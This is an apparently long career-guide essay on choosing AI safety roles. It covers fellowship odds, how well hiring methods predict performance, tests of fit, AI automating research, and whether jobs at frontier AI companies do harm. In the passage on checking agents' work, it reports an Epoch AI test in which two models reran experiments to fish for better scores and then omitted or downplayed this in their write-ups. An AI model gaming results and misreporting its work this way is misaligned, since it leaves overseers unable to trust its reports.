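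If one applicant in ten has a 21% chance at every programme and the other nine have a 1% chance, the average is still 3%. After ten applications, the strong applicant has a 91% chance of at least one offer and each of the others has about 10%. The average chance is therefore 18%, not the 26% it would be if everyone had a 3% chance at each programme. The average is little help to applicants who don't know which group they are in.

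*Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, the Pivotal research fellowship's post about its own odds, argues that low acceptance rates put people off too easily, since a given person's chance may be well above the base rate. Pivotal was recruiting when it published this, but the point is right. Still, most applicants can't be much above average. Someone who has published in the field, or whose work a mentor knows, has a reason to expect better odds, but enthusiasm is a poor reason because nearly every applicant has it.

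The applicant who described that season spent 22 hours on MATS: four on the general application, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. MATS made no offer, and the applicant had heard that it accepted 8% that round. If every application took 22 hours, someone with an 8% chance would spend 275 hours per expected offer, and someone with a 3% chance would spend 733 hours, or about 18 working weeks. The actual time is lower, because applicants can reuse answers and most never reach the work test. It is still high enough to be worth comparing with other uses of the time, such as writing directly to a researcher whose work the applicant could help with.

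### What happens to fellows afterwards?

The 80% retention rate that MATS reports for its alumni has some outside support. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found about the same rate in 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Clay decided who worked in AI safety using AI tools and quick personal judgement, without a formal definition, and describes the result as directional. The profiles include current fellows but leave out anyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left the field has less reason to mention it. If the profiles covered half of all alumni, and only 40% of the other half had stayed in the field, the true figure would be 60%.

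A fellowship may not lead straight to a job either. In Clay's data, 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20% for ERA, a programme in Cambridge, and 7% for MATS. A commenter on the post thought this was fine, since some people need six months to change careers and others need three.

Even a perfect retention figure would not show what a fellowship adds. Programmes that accept 3% of applicants choose unusually able and committed people, many of whom would have found work in the field anyway. If 60% of fellows would have done so, a fellowship with 80% retention moved only one fellow in five into the field. Clay called this the most important open question about the data and was still looking for a way to answer it.

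### How well can anyone predict performance?

A rejection is evidence about an applicant's fit only if the people selecting could recognise good fit. Psychologists measure this ability with the correlation between candidates' scores when they apply and their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

For two decades, the standard estimates of how well hiring methods predict job performance came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. It put the correlation at 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for both structured interviews and tests of general mental ability. Researchers can usually measure performance only for the people an employer hired, so they adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. Paul Sackett and three colleagues revised the estimates in 2022, in *Revisiting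 Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, arguing that earlier reviews had often adjusted too much.

| Method | Correlation with job performance, 2022 estimate | Chance of ranking two random candidates correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

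The last column is calculated from the correlations, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves. Flipping a coin would give 50%. Years of experience predicted performance less well than any method in the table, with a correlation below 0.1, so the engineer's ten years at a large company are, on their own, weak evidence of how the engineer would do at the evaluator.

These weak correlations matter most when a programme accepts very few people. Suppose a fellowship admits the top 3% of applicants on a test that correlates 0.42 with later performance. Only about one in six of those admitted would be among the 3% of applicants who would have performed best. That is five times better than a lottery, but the fellowship still rejects most of the best applicants. Reviewers who must read thousands of applications in a few weeks probably do worse.

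The correlations come mostly from ordinary jobs, where supervisors rate their staff, and performance in AI safety research may be harder or easier to predict. Combining several methods predicts better than using any one of them. But a single rejection or acceptance should change an applicant's view of their own ability only slightly. Someone who gets into a famous programme on the first try may have been lucky, and should keep checking whether the work suits them.

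### Cheap tests of fit

Applicants can learn more about their own fit than reviewers can, because applicants have more time and can try the work. The tests below are ordered from least to most time and money required, with rough estimates.

| Test | Cost | What it can reveal | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with three people who do the job | 3–5 hours | What they spend their days on, and what made others quit | Whether you would be good at it |
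| A weekend project | 15–20 hours | Whether you enjoy the work enough to finish something without a deadline | How good the result is, unless an expert looks at it |
| A work sample for an employer | About 20 hours, including the application | Whether your work meets a standard that somebody really uses | How you would choose problems, or work with a team |
| A short contract | One to three months, often part-time and paid | Whether colleagues use what you make, and whether they ask you back | How you would do with less direction |
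| A fellowship | 10 to 20 weeks, usually full-time | How you do research with a good mentor, and what that mentor thinks of you | Whether you could do it alone |

A weekend project is often the most informative test for the time it takes. An engineer who wants to build tests for the evaluator could write a small one for a harmless ability, run it on a public model and ask a researcher what is wrong with it. ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp for engineers moving into AI safety, has put its whole curriculum online, so anyone can try a few days of it before applying.

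Suppose the engineer initially estimates a 30% chance of being a good fit. A good fit would produce a promising project 80% of the time, and a poor fit 30% of the time. A promising result should raise the engineer's estimate to 53%, and a disappointing one should lower it to 11%, so one weekend's work could substantially change the career decision. Without a competent reviewer, though, the engineer may not be able to tell whether the result was promising.

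Longer tests reveal more than short ones, as Open Philanthropy found with its in-person trial. But a fellowship is an expensive way to learn that you dislike research. MATS pays $1,250 a week for 12 weeks, or $15,000. If the engineer earns $200,000 a year, they would lose about $31,000 in pay by taking part, and would also take the risk of leaving a job. A part-time remote programme costs much less and is easier to get into.

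Experienced people may have other ways to enter the field. For example, cleverhack lists a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a residency at Anthropic, lasting six weeks to six months, for established technical leaders. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, runs a London track for people in communications, operations and programme management. These programmes draw different applicants from the students who apply to MATS, so the MATS acceptance rate is a poor guide to the chances of getting into them.

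### When to stop

A test is worth running only if some result would change what you do next. If the engineer would take the evaluator's offer however the weekend project went, the project isn't a test. Neither is a fourth conversation that repeats the first three.

Knowing when to give up on a path is harder. In the example where one applicant in ten has a 21% chance and the rest have 1%, an applicant who doesn't know which group they are in starts with a 3% chance per application. After five rejections, the chance for the next one is 1.7%, and after ten it is 1.2%. At 22 hours each, further applications would then take about 1,800 hours per expected offer. Real applicants probably differ less than this, so each rejection should lower the estimate by less. But it should still lower it, and after ten rejections, finding out what was wrong with the applications is usually a better use of a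 week than sending another with the same answers.

The stage at which someone is rejected also matters. Someone who reaches the final stage three times without an offer is probably close to the bar and unlucky, and should keep applying. An applicant who never gets past the written stage has learned very little about their research ability, because nobody has seen any of their research. They should change the application or show their work to a researcher directly. If two or three people who know the field look at a serious piece of work and all think it is well below what a job would need, that is much stronger evidence than ten form rejections.

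Setting the limit in advance helps. The engineer might decide to spend six months of evenings and eight applications on research, then look at operations or security if no programme has invited them to take a work test. People who set no limit tend either to quit after the first painful rejection or to carry on for years because they have already spent so long. Stopping one path doesn't mean someone can't help.

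### Will the shortage outlast the training?

Vacancies show what employers need in the coming year, but training for a new field can take several years. If many people read the same list of shortages and start training at once, they will finish at about the same time, and the later ones may find that the bottleneck is now elsewhere. Economists call the resulting swings between shortage and surplus a cobweb cycle.

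To compare starting now with training first, we can add up the expected value of each future year:

value of a plan = p1v1 + p2v2 + … + pnvn

In year *t*, *pt* is the chance that the shortage persists and a person in the role can still reduce the risk. *vt* is the net good you would do in the role that year if both are true. For a year spent training, *vt* is zero.

Suppose the engineer could do 100 points of good a year by starting now, or 200 a year after two years of training, and looks ten years ahead. How quickly *p* falls depends partly on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human intellectual work. Under short timelines, suppose *p* falls by 40% a year, because AI may soon do the job itself or the most dangerous period may be over. Under long timelines, suppose it falls by 5% a year.

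| | Start now | Train for two years | How much training must multiply yearly value to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 248 | 177 | 2.8 |
| Long timelines | 803 | 1,215 | 1.3 |

Training first is much better than starting now if timelines are long, but worse if they are short. Training doubles what the engineer can do, but with short timelines, nearly two-thirds of the total value of starting now comes in the two years that training would take.

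If both cases are equally likely, averaging the rows gives 525 for starting now and 696 for training. Training comes out ahead mainly because the long case contains more useful years. But a year of work may matter more if few years are left. If the world has only three years to make advanced AI safe, each year's work is a large share of all the safety work that anybody will ever do. The two plans would come out equal if a year's work mattered about six times as much under short timelines as under long ones. That isn't absurd, but nobody has measured it. However, a newcomer may achieve less per year under short timelines, when experienced people have little time to explain things.

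The comparison slightly undervalues starting now, because people learn at work. If the engineer's output rose from 100 to 150 after two years in the role, starting now would be worth 293 points under short timelines and 1,106 under long ones. It would then be only slightly worse than the alternative under long timelines. This is a good reason to prefer a job that teaches you something, if you can get one, over a course.

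A shortage also tends to last longer when the skill takes longer to learn. So many people are finishing fellowships that a shortage of junior researchers who can run standard experiments could disappear within months. A shortage of people who can direct a research team will last longer, because a 12-week fellowship is too short to teach that. But newcomers face the same delay, so the most promising shortages are in skills that would take most people years to learn and would take you only a few months. The mechanical engineer is in that position with masks, and a virologist may be with tests of AI models.

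Waiting reduces the value of your work even if you need no training. Many fellowships have only one or two application rounds a year. MATS closed applications on 6 September 2026 for a programme that starts on 19 January 2027, so someone who decides to apply this December must wait for the summer round. If *p* falls by 40% a year, a six-month delay makes every later year of work about 23% less valuable.

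### What happens when AI does more of the research

For a research job, *p* depends on how fast AI learns to do the job. OpenAI estimates that on delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed 23% without human intervention in March 2026 and 46% by October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may come from better delegation, because researchers also changed which tasks they gave to the agents.

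If the odds of success kept growing at that rate, agents would complete about 95% of the shorter tasks by July 2028. Somebody who started two years of training today would then have five months of training left. Two data points can't establish a trend, and the last few per cent may be much harder than the rest. But spending two years learning to do three-hour tasks looks like a poor plan.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. An engineer with years of experience on large, fragile systems still has skills that agents mostly lack.

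Checking becomes more valuable as agents improve. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. Delegating it takes half an hour of explaining and checking, and if the agent fails, the researcher has to do the whole task. At a 23% success rate, delegation takes 2.8 hours on average and saves 6% of the researcher's time. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours and saves 29%. But if explaining and checking take an hour and a half, delegation wastes time even at 46%. So agents are much more useful to researchers who can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, and others may be better off without them.

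Checking is hard partly because agents misreport their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each, asked them to invent a training method, and compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed down training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them better scores, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out, so the researchers had to check everything.

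Epoch's results give some reason to doubt that AI will soon carry out experiments and leave the ideas to people. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training still failed to match it, so carrying out an idea was also an obstacle. Ideas may not stay scarce for long. OpenAI's researchers sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher told OpenAI that they had "no confidence" their advantage in ideas would last.

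AI can also speed up a field long before it can run a research project alone. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, though other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

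Skills are probably becoming less scarce fastest where a computer can easily score the results, as in monitoring a run, testing variants of a known method or writing a small tool. Employers already expect to need fewer juniors for such work. Routine office work may follow. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's own tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two models scored 65% on average.

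People who can do three kinds of work look likely to become scarcer, at least for a few years. The first is reviewing, because AI agents produce more results than people can check, and fields will need reviewers who notice when an experiment doesn't support the conclusions drawn from it. The second is deciding which questions agents should work on, which no automatic score can settle in safety research. The third is work that depends on who does it, such as that of an official with a security clearance, a grantmaker whom a foundation trusts with its money, or an expert whom Chinese counterparts will agree to meet. AI can draft briefings for these people, but a foreign ministry won't negotiate with an AI in their place.

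This is a reason for the software engineer to learn to find faults in tests that agents have built, rather than to build more tests by hand. Before accepting the offer, the engineer could ask the evaluator which tasks its staff have handed to agents in the past six months and what they now do with the time saved.

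## Could the role do more harm than good?

Suppose the software engineer gets a second offer, from a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models. Its training runs keep crashing, and few people have the engineer's ten years of experience keeping large, fragile systems running. The next candidate is much weaker, and the engineer could start without learning new skills. The job does well on scarcity, replaceability and fit. But if the engineer believes that more powerful models are dangerous and that the world needs more time to prepare for them, they would expect fixing the crashes to do harm, and to do more harm the better they are at it.

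Scarcity and fit affect how large a role's effect is. Whether the effect is good or bad is a separate question.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) concludes that the great majority of jobs at frontier AI companies, including those in marketing and product design, speed up progress towards very powerful AI. It suggests avoiding work that mainly speeds up that progress while nobody knows how to build such systems safely. The main exceptions are research on making models safe, information security, and work on the policies that govern releases.

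Safety work can speed up AI development too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control. It arguably also sped up the whole field, because models are much more useful when they do what people want.

Some invented numbers show how easily the two effects could cancel out. Suppose an extra month of preparation would lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a safety researcher at the company would directly lower it by 0.001 points. The researcher's direct benefit then equals that of a hundredth of a month of extra preparation, or about seven hours. If the research also makes the company's models more useful, and so brings dangerous AI forward by more than seven hours, the work does net harm. Nobody can measure a speed-up of seven hours, so it isn't surprising that well-informed people disagree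 about whether the same job is good or bad.

Speeding up AI progress isn't always harmful. If AI companies slowed down now while the world's stock of computing power kept growing, progress might be faster later, when fast progress is more dangerous. A cautious company in the lead might also keep reckless ones out of the field. Both arguments could be right, but people could use them to justify nearly every job at a company that considers itself cautious, including fixing its training runs.

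### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team studying how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why he was joining a company whose technology he thinks has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He was going to help write the specification for Anthropic's AI model, Claude, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have.

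Carlsmith himself raises the objection that this may be the wrong bottleneck. Building a model that obeys its specification is much harder than writing "do not take over the world" in one, so most of the takeover risk may come from models that disobey their specification, whatever it says.

Carlsmith thinks the work is worth trying anyway. A model could cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, much as King Midas got exactly what he wished for. Many cases fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience, and the content of a specification may affect how well a company can train a model to follow it. A good specification might also help against other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. Carlsmith also thought his background suited the job especially well, and he expected to learn a lot about how AI companies work even if he didn't stay. The arguments about specifications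 are good reasons to think they matter, but weaker evidence that they are what AI safety most lacks.

Many people would object to the employer before considering the job itself. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without it. But he warns that anyone who imagines this must also consider what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

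He doesn't think the answer settles whether he should work there. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect to do harm. But one person's work there can still do more good than harm. Suppose a company with 2,000 staff does 10,000 points of harm a year, an average of five points each. A security engineer who adds five points of harm by helping the company succeed, but prevents thefts that would have done 20, does a net 15 points of good. A company that does good overall can also employ people whose work is harmful.

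Carlsmith adds that a job might be wrong to take even if it has good results. His intuition is that working at an AI company is right for at least some of the safety researchers he knows there. But he likes these people and was about to join them, so his intuition shouldn't persuade anyone with the opposite one.

He concedes four costs of safety-minded people working at Anthropic.

| Cost | What Carlsmith did about it | What remains |
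|---|---|---|
| Too many of the field's safety researchers work at one company | Very little; he says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" | Groupthink, and skills that might be more useful elsewhere |
| Limits on speech | Agreed in advance that he needs approval only for writing about his work at Anthropic | Social pressure, confidential information and lack of time |
| Money that may bend his judgement | Plans to keep his finances comfortable if he leaves or the shares lose value | Some risk that pay and shares will still influence him |
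| Apparent endorsement of the company | Published his disagreements with it | Most people who hear where he works will never read them |

The post contains some of the strongest criticism of AI companies by anyone who has joined one. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, Anthropic included, try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. One reader said the post reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Others replied that Carlsmith finds the objections weaker than this reader does.

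The same reader made a better point: Carlsmith could have worked toward an international treaty instead, as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker. Carlsmith writes that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that publicly. So readers can check most of his case for the job, but they can't check how he compared it with the alternatives, which is the most important part.

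### What do companies gain from safety staff?

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to customers. If so, a safety team can speed up a company without working on its most capable models. For example, a respected safety researcher's presence might persuade two excellent engineers that the company is a decent place to work. If they would otherwise have left AI, their work for the company should be weighed against the researcher's safety work, but the harm is much smaller if they would otherwise have joined a rival. The essay also warns that managers can tell employees to do work they never agreed to do, and fire them if they refuse.

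Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first". Two of the company's safety leads publicly agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who runs another team there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

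Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic when they wrote this. They largely agree with Coxon about the danger, and their different jobs may partly explain their different choices. Coxon did research on training models, which is close to the work the company wants our engineer to do. Hubinger studies how to make models safe. Under 80,000 Hours' rule, Coxon could be right to leave and Hubinger right to stay.

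Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of what he believes than of how Anthropic behaves. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gave up money to go, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he was worried that it would have to cut corners later.

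There are signs of that pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his letter on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", though he didn't name a particular decision. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month. That policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic will apply as its models become more dangerous. Carlsmith had warned three months earlier that companies can revise such voluntary policies, especially as competition intensifies.

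### Would the race slow down without them?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, told Wiblin in July 2025 that too many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. If Anthropic withdrew from the race, he said, those companies would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit people who want to win. He thinks critics misunderstand the race because they imagine that every company would like to slow down but feels forced to keep up with the others. In that case, racing would be like littering, where everyone would be better off if people who think alike all stopped.

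He also expects that AI progress would slow slightly if everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome the delay in itself, but thinks their absence would do more harm than good. A leading company can make responsible behaviour an advantage in recruiting, tell the world what its models can do, and develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. For example, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within a year.

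That example now also supports the critics. If rivals copied the policy when it was strict, they may feel free to weaken their versions now that Anthropic has loosened it.

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, a co-founder of the company, so he has a large financial stake in its success, which is a reason to check his argument carefully. Events since the interview support only part of it. In July 2026, employees of several frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reports more than 1,100 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic, while Nolan reports more than 1,300. Pachocki later supported binding rules that might slow every company down. So at least some of the people leading the race would like to slow down together, a situation that Karnofsky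 said did not explain the race.

But signing a letter requires little sacrifice. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, the month after the letter. One determined company is also enough to keep a race going, and Carlsmith expects some to press ahead whatever the others do.

Karnofsky is probably right that Anthropic would achieve little by withdrawing alone. That helps justify safety work at a company that will exist anyway, but it's a much weaker reason to fix the training runs, because that would speed up a race he would prefer to be slower. He also thinks that groups outside the companies can do just as much good, and that the risk can't become really low without government policy.

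### One of many, or the only one?

In July 2026 Kidd, who runs MATS Research, and Geoffrey Irving argued that a unique senior post at a nonprofit or government body can matter more than being one of many equally senior people at a company. Irving had made that kind of move himself, from leading a team at Google DeepMind to what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. One reason he gave in *Why I joined AISI* was that coordination is important and under-resourced.

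In the mentor example from earlier, suppose a company has 40 senior safety researchers and enough supervision for all its juniors. A forty-first senior researcher would add only their own research, worth 30 points a year. At a government institute with no senior researcher, the same person could do half as much research, worth 15 points, and supervise four juniors whose projects are worth 15 points each, for a total of 75 points. None of that work would help a company build a more powerful model.

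A company can offer stronger models, more computing power and access to decision-makers, which an institute often can't. These might double the value of a researcher's work, but in this example that would bring the company's total only to 60. Some jobs also exist only at a company. Carlsmith could have criticised Claude's specification from outside, but he could hardly have helped write it. Outsiders sometimes get access to a company's models and staff, as METR did at Anthropic, but the company may redact what they publish.

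The post must also be unique. Most of the advantage disappears if the institute could hire somebody equally senior next month, or if ministers ignore its advice, however good its only expert is. Kidd and Irving aren't neutral, because Kidd runs one nonprofit in the field and sits on the boards of others, and Irving was defending the kind of choice he had made. But their argument fits Carlsmith's concession that too much of the field's talent works in one place.

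It applies less directly to our engineer, who has never led safety research. The engineer can still ask each employer how many of its staff could do the same job. If the company has 200 people who understand large systems and the evaluator has none, the engineer's ten years of experience are probably worth more at the evaluator.

### "Someone else would do it anyway"

The engineer might justify taking the company's job by saying that the runner-up would fix the training runs too. 80,000 Hours considers this a weak excuse. An employer's first choice will probably do the work better than the second, which does more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so another willing applicant probably lets them do more work.

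The excuse that someone else would do the job anyway is even weaker once we count what that person would do instead. Suppose the engineer would do 300 points of harm a year in the job and the runner-up would do 250, a difference of only 50. If the engineer takes the job, the runner-up might join another AI company and do 200 points of harm there, and the engineer would give up 200 points of good elsewhere.

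net effect = (−300 + 250) − 200 − 200 = −450

Even if the runner-up left AI for a harmless job, the net effect would be −250.

MacAskill used replaceability in 2013 to defend earning to give in finance, but he set limits on the argument. *If you want to do the most good*, an essay on an Oxford ethics blog, reports that he accepted it for "morally controversial" careers such as banking, but not for "reprehensible" ones such as contract killing or drug dealing. He thought a morally sensitive person would be unlikely to manage a reprehensible career, and that anyone who did would lose influence over others and damage effective altruism's reputation.

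The essay replies that neither reason separates the two groups. People who do terrible things often think of themselves as good. Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, built houses, schools and health centres. Bankers were unpopular after the 2008 financial crisis, while some communities in Mexico and Colombia admire drug dealers. The essay concludes that the argument has "no moral limit to what it can justify". This is true of the argument on its own, but MacAskill also gave reasons that don't depend on consequences, which the essay deliberately sets aside.

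In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed such a limit. In his view, a career is reprehensible if it involves acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights, but replaceability can count if the career only contributes indirectly to some harm. The essayist replied with the example of ten killers who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill alone. Each of them still seems to have done something terrible.

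Work at an AI company is hard to place on either side of Chappell's line. No one engineer builds a dangerous model, and nobody there intends a catastrophe. But many employees can foresee one, and Carlsmith thinks that private companies shouldn't have the power to endanger all of humanity. Someone who agrees with him can still defend taking a job that lowers the risk, but if the job raises the risk, it is much harder to defend on the grounds that someone else in the job would have raised it almost as much.

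### Harm by accident

People can also do harm in roles that seem uncontroversial. A virologist who writes test questions for the evaluator needs to know which steps in making a virus are hardest. Publishing a list of those steps, with answers, could help the attackers the test was meant to stop. A paper explaining how someone might get around DNA screening could also help them.

One mistake by a well-meaning researcher is enough to release dangerous information. Suppose ten researchers independently discover the same dangerous method, and each has a 90% chance of realising that they shouldn't publish it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking experienced colleagues before they publish, and by treating even one well-argued objection as a reason to wait. Instead of publishing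 the details, they can often share them only with the DNA companies or officials who need them.

Weak work can also do harm by taking up the time of experienced supervisors, who are scarce in AI safety. A newcomer whose project needs rescuing every week may use up time that two others could have used well. This is a reason to tell a mentor early when a project is failing, but not a reason for beginners to stay away, since everyone needs help at first.

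Poor work can also make people stop listening. Suppose the engineer's test wrongly shows that a new model is dangerous, and the company delays a release for two months before anyone finds the bug. In the earlier example, managers had a 50% chance of believing a warning. If the false alarm cut that to 25%, every later test would be worth half as much, including those built by other people. An inexperienced campaigner can do similar damage by giving a senator a false statistic. Carlsmith similarly thinks Anthropic should be careful how often it raises the alarm.

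### When to leave

The engineer might turn down the training job and still consider a different one at the same company, such as protecting its models from theft. The case for that job is much stronger, but it could stop holding after a year. 80,000 Hours advises people to be willing to leave if they come to think the work is harmful. This is hard because colleagues gradually change each other's views, and high pay makes it easy to put off the decision.

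The engineer should write down some conditions before the first day, while it is still easy to imagine saying no. Each should describe something a friend could check. The company's own promises are a poor substitute, because the company can change them.

1. Over any three months, more than a third of the engineer's time goes into making models more capable.
2. After a year, the engineer can't name a theft, a release or a safeguard that went differently because of the work.
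3. The company weakens a safety commitment that the engineer relied on when joining, and two knowledgeable friends outside the company don't find its explanation convincing.
4. The company stops the engineer from expressing personal views about AI risk, or asks for a promise not to criticise it after leaving.
5. The engineer learns of a serious danger, reports it to the people responsible, and sees no action by an agreed date.

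The fourth condition has been an issue at AI companies before. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Anthropic also had secret agreements of this kind, which it has since dropped. Carlsmith settled his own terms before he joined, and says he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from the public writing he wants to do.

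The chance to raise the alarm at a critical moment shouldn't be the main reason to take one of these jobs, though it sometimes is. A company may show its most sensitive information only to senior staff, and an employee who goes public can usually do so only once. 80,000 Hours thinks that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations often make no difference and can backfire.

The engineer should give the list to someone outside the company who will ask about it every six months. Saving a year's living costs and keeping spending below a nonprofit salary also helps. Otherwise the engineer may recognise that a condition has come true but be unable to afford to act on it.

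Shares also need planning. If $100,000 worth of the engineer's shares vest every three months, leaving costs least just after a vesting date, so that is a good time for a review. But if a condition for leaving is met a month before the next date, waiting for the shares means doing another month of work that the engineer had already decided not to do.

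## How do you weigh the role against your other options?

Once the engineer has ruled out every job that seems likely to do harm, several good options may remain, and taking one usually means giving up the others. To see the whole choice, we can go back to when the engineer still worked at the large company and had no offers.

### What each option has to beat

Staying in your job and donating is a convenient baseline for other options to beat, because money is easy to count. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* suggests finding the best-paid harmless job you would do well in, then estimating how much you could donate and how much good the money would do.

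Jeff Kaufman, the blogger who wrote about the replaceable surgeon, has tried both donating to charity and working directly on a problem. In an example from 80,000 Hours, he earns $250,000 a year as a software engineer at Google and donates half, almost enough to pay two nonprofit chief executives $65,000 each. The donation helps only if good chief executives are short of funding. In 2022 he left Google for a project that monitors wastewater for new pandemics, and he now expects to do most of his good through his work.

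A donation does less good when a field already has plenty of money. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that Coefficient Giving alone plans to spend over $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, well above Hazell's rough estimate for all the field's grantmakers. But small donors can sometimes fund work that large ones can't. For example, an evaluator with METR's rule on gifts could accept $40,000 from our engineer but no money from Anthropic's new millionaires.

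A second direct role has to do more good than both the donation and the first role, after subtracting what the runner-up for each role would have achieved. Training, or a job taken mainly for career capital, has to improve your later work enough to outweigh the useful work you give up now.

Founding an organisation is the better choice only if you would do more good that way than by taking the same idea to an existing one. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that good founders multiply other people's work and get too little status for it. He is a founder himself and admits the obvious conflict of interest. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, also by a recent founder, says existing organisations can't grow fast enough to use all the available talent, but grants that joining one is normally wiser because you get mentorship. A commenter on Kidd's essay replies that founders must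 constantly make hard judgements with no mentor and often no clear feedback, so many of their organisations will be mediocre.

Mediocre organisations can be worse than failed ones because they go on using money and staff. Suppose a new organisation has a 10% chance of doing as much good each year as a $2 million donation, a 40% chance of closing quickly with little lost, and a 50% chance of surviving while employing people who would do $100,000 more good a year elsewhere. Its expected value is $200,000 − $50,000, or $150,000 a year. A founder who left out the mediocre case would estimate $200,000, which is a third too high.

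You can also keep your current job and help part-time. 80,000 Hours describes a corporate lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and volunteers for work that a charity could buy at the minimum wage. By working one more paid hour and donating the money, the lawyer could fund about 100 hours of that work. Many salaried people, however, can't earn more by working an extra hour. Volunteering also makes more sense when the skill is scarce. An engineer might help an evaluator more by spending Saturday mornings finding faults in tests that AI agents have built than by donating, provided somebody there has time to explain the work and use the results.

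### One choice in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. If the engineer stays in their current job, they can donate $40,000 a year. They could instead seek a job testing AI models, with a 15% chance of an offer, or a job running operations at an AI safety nonprofit, with a 30% chance. They would donate nothing in either new job. They think that hiring them instead of the next candidate would do as much good as an extra $200,000 a year in donations for the testing job, and $150,000 a year for the operations job.

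A job's value is hard to express in donations. 80,000 Hours suggests asking organisations whether they would rather have your work or the money you could give. It is better to include the runner-up by asking, "Would you prefer me, or your second choice and $100,000 a year?" The 2018 survey showed how rough such answers are, but if the manager would take the money without hesitating, an estimate of $200,000 is probably too high.

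If both employers make offers, the engineer should choose testing, which is worth $50,000 a year more. Before any offer, the engineer also has to consider the chance of getting one. A rejection leaves them where they are, still donating $40,000.

expected gain = chance of an offer × (value of the job − value of staying)

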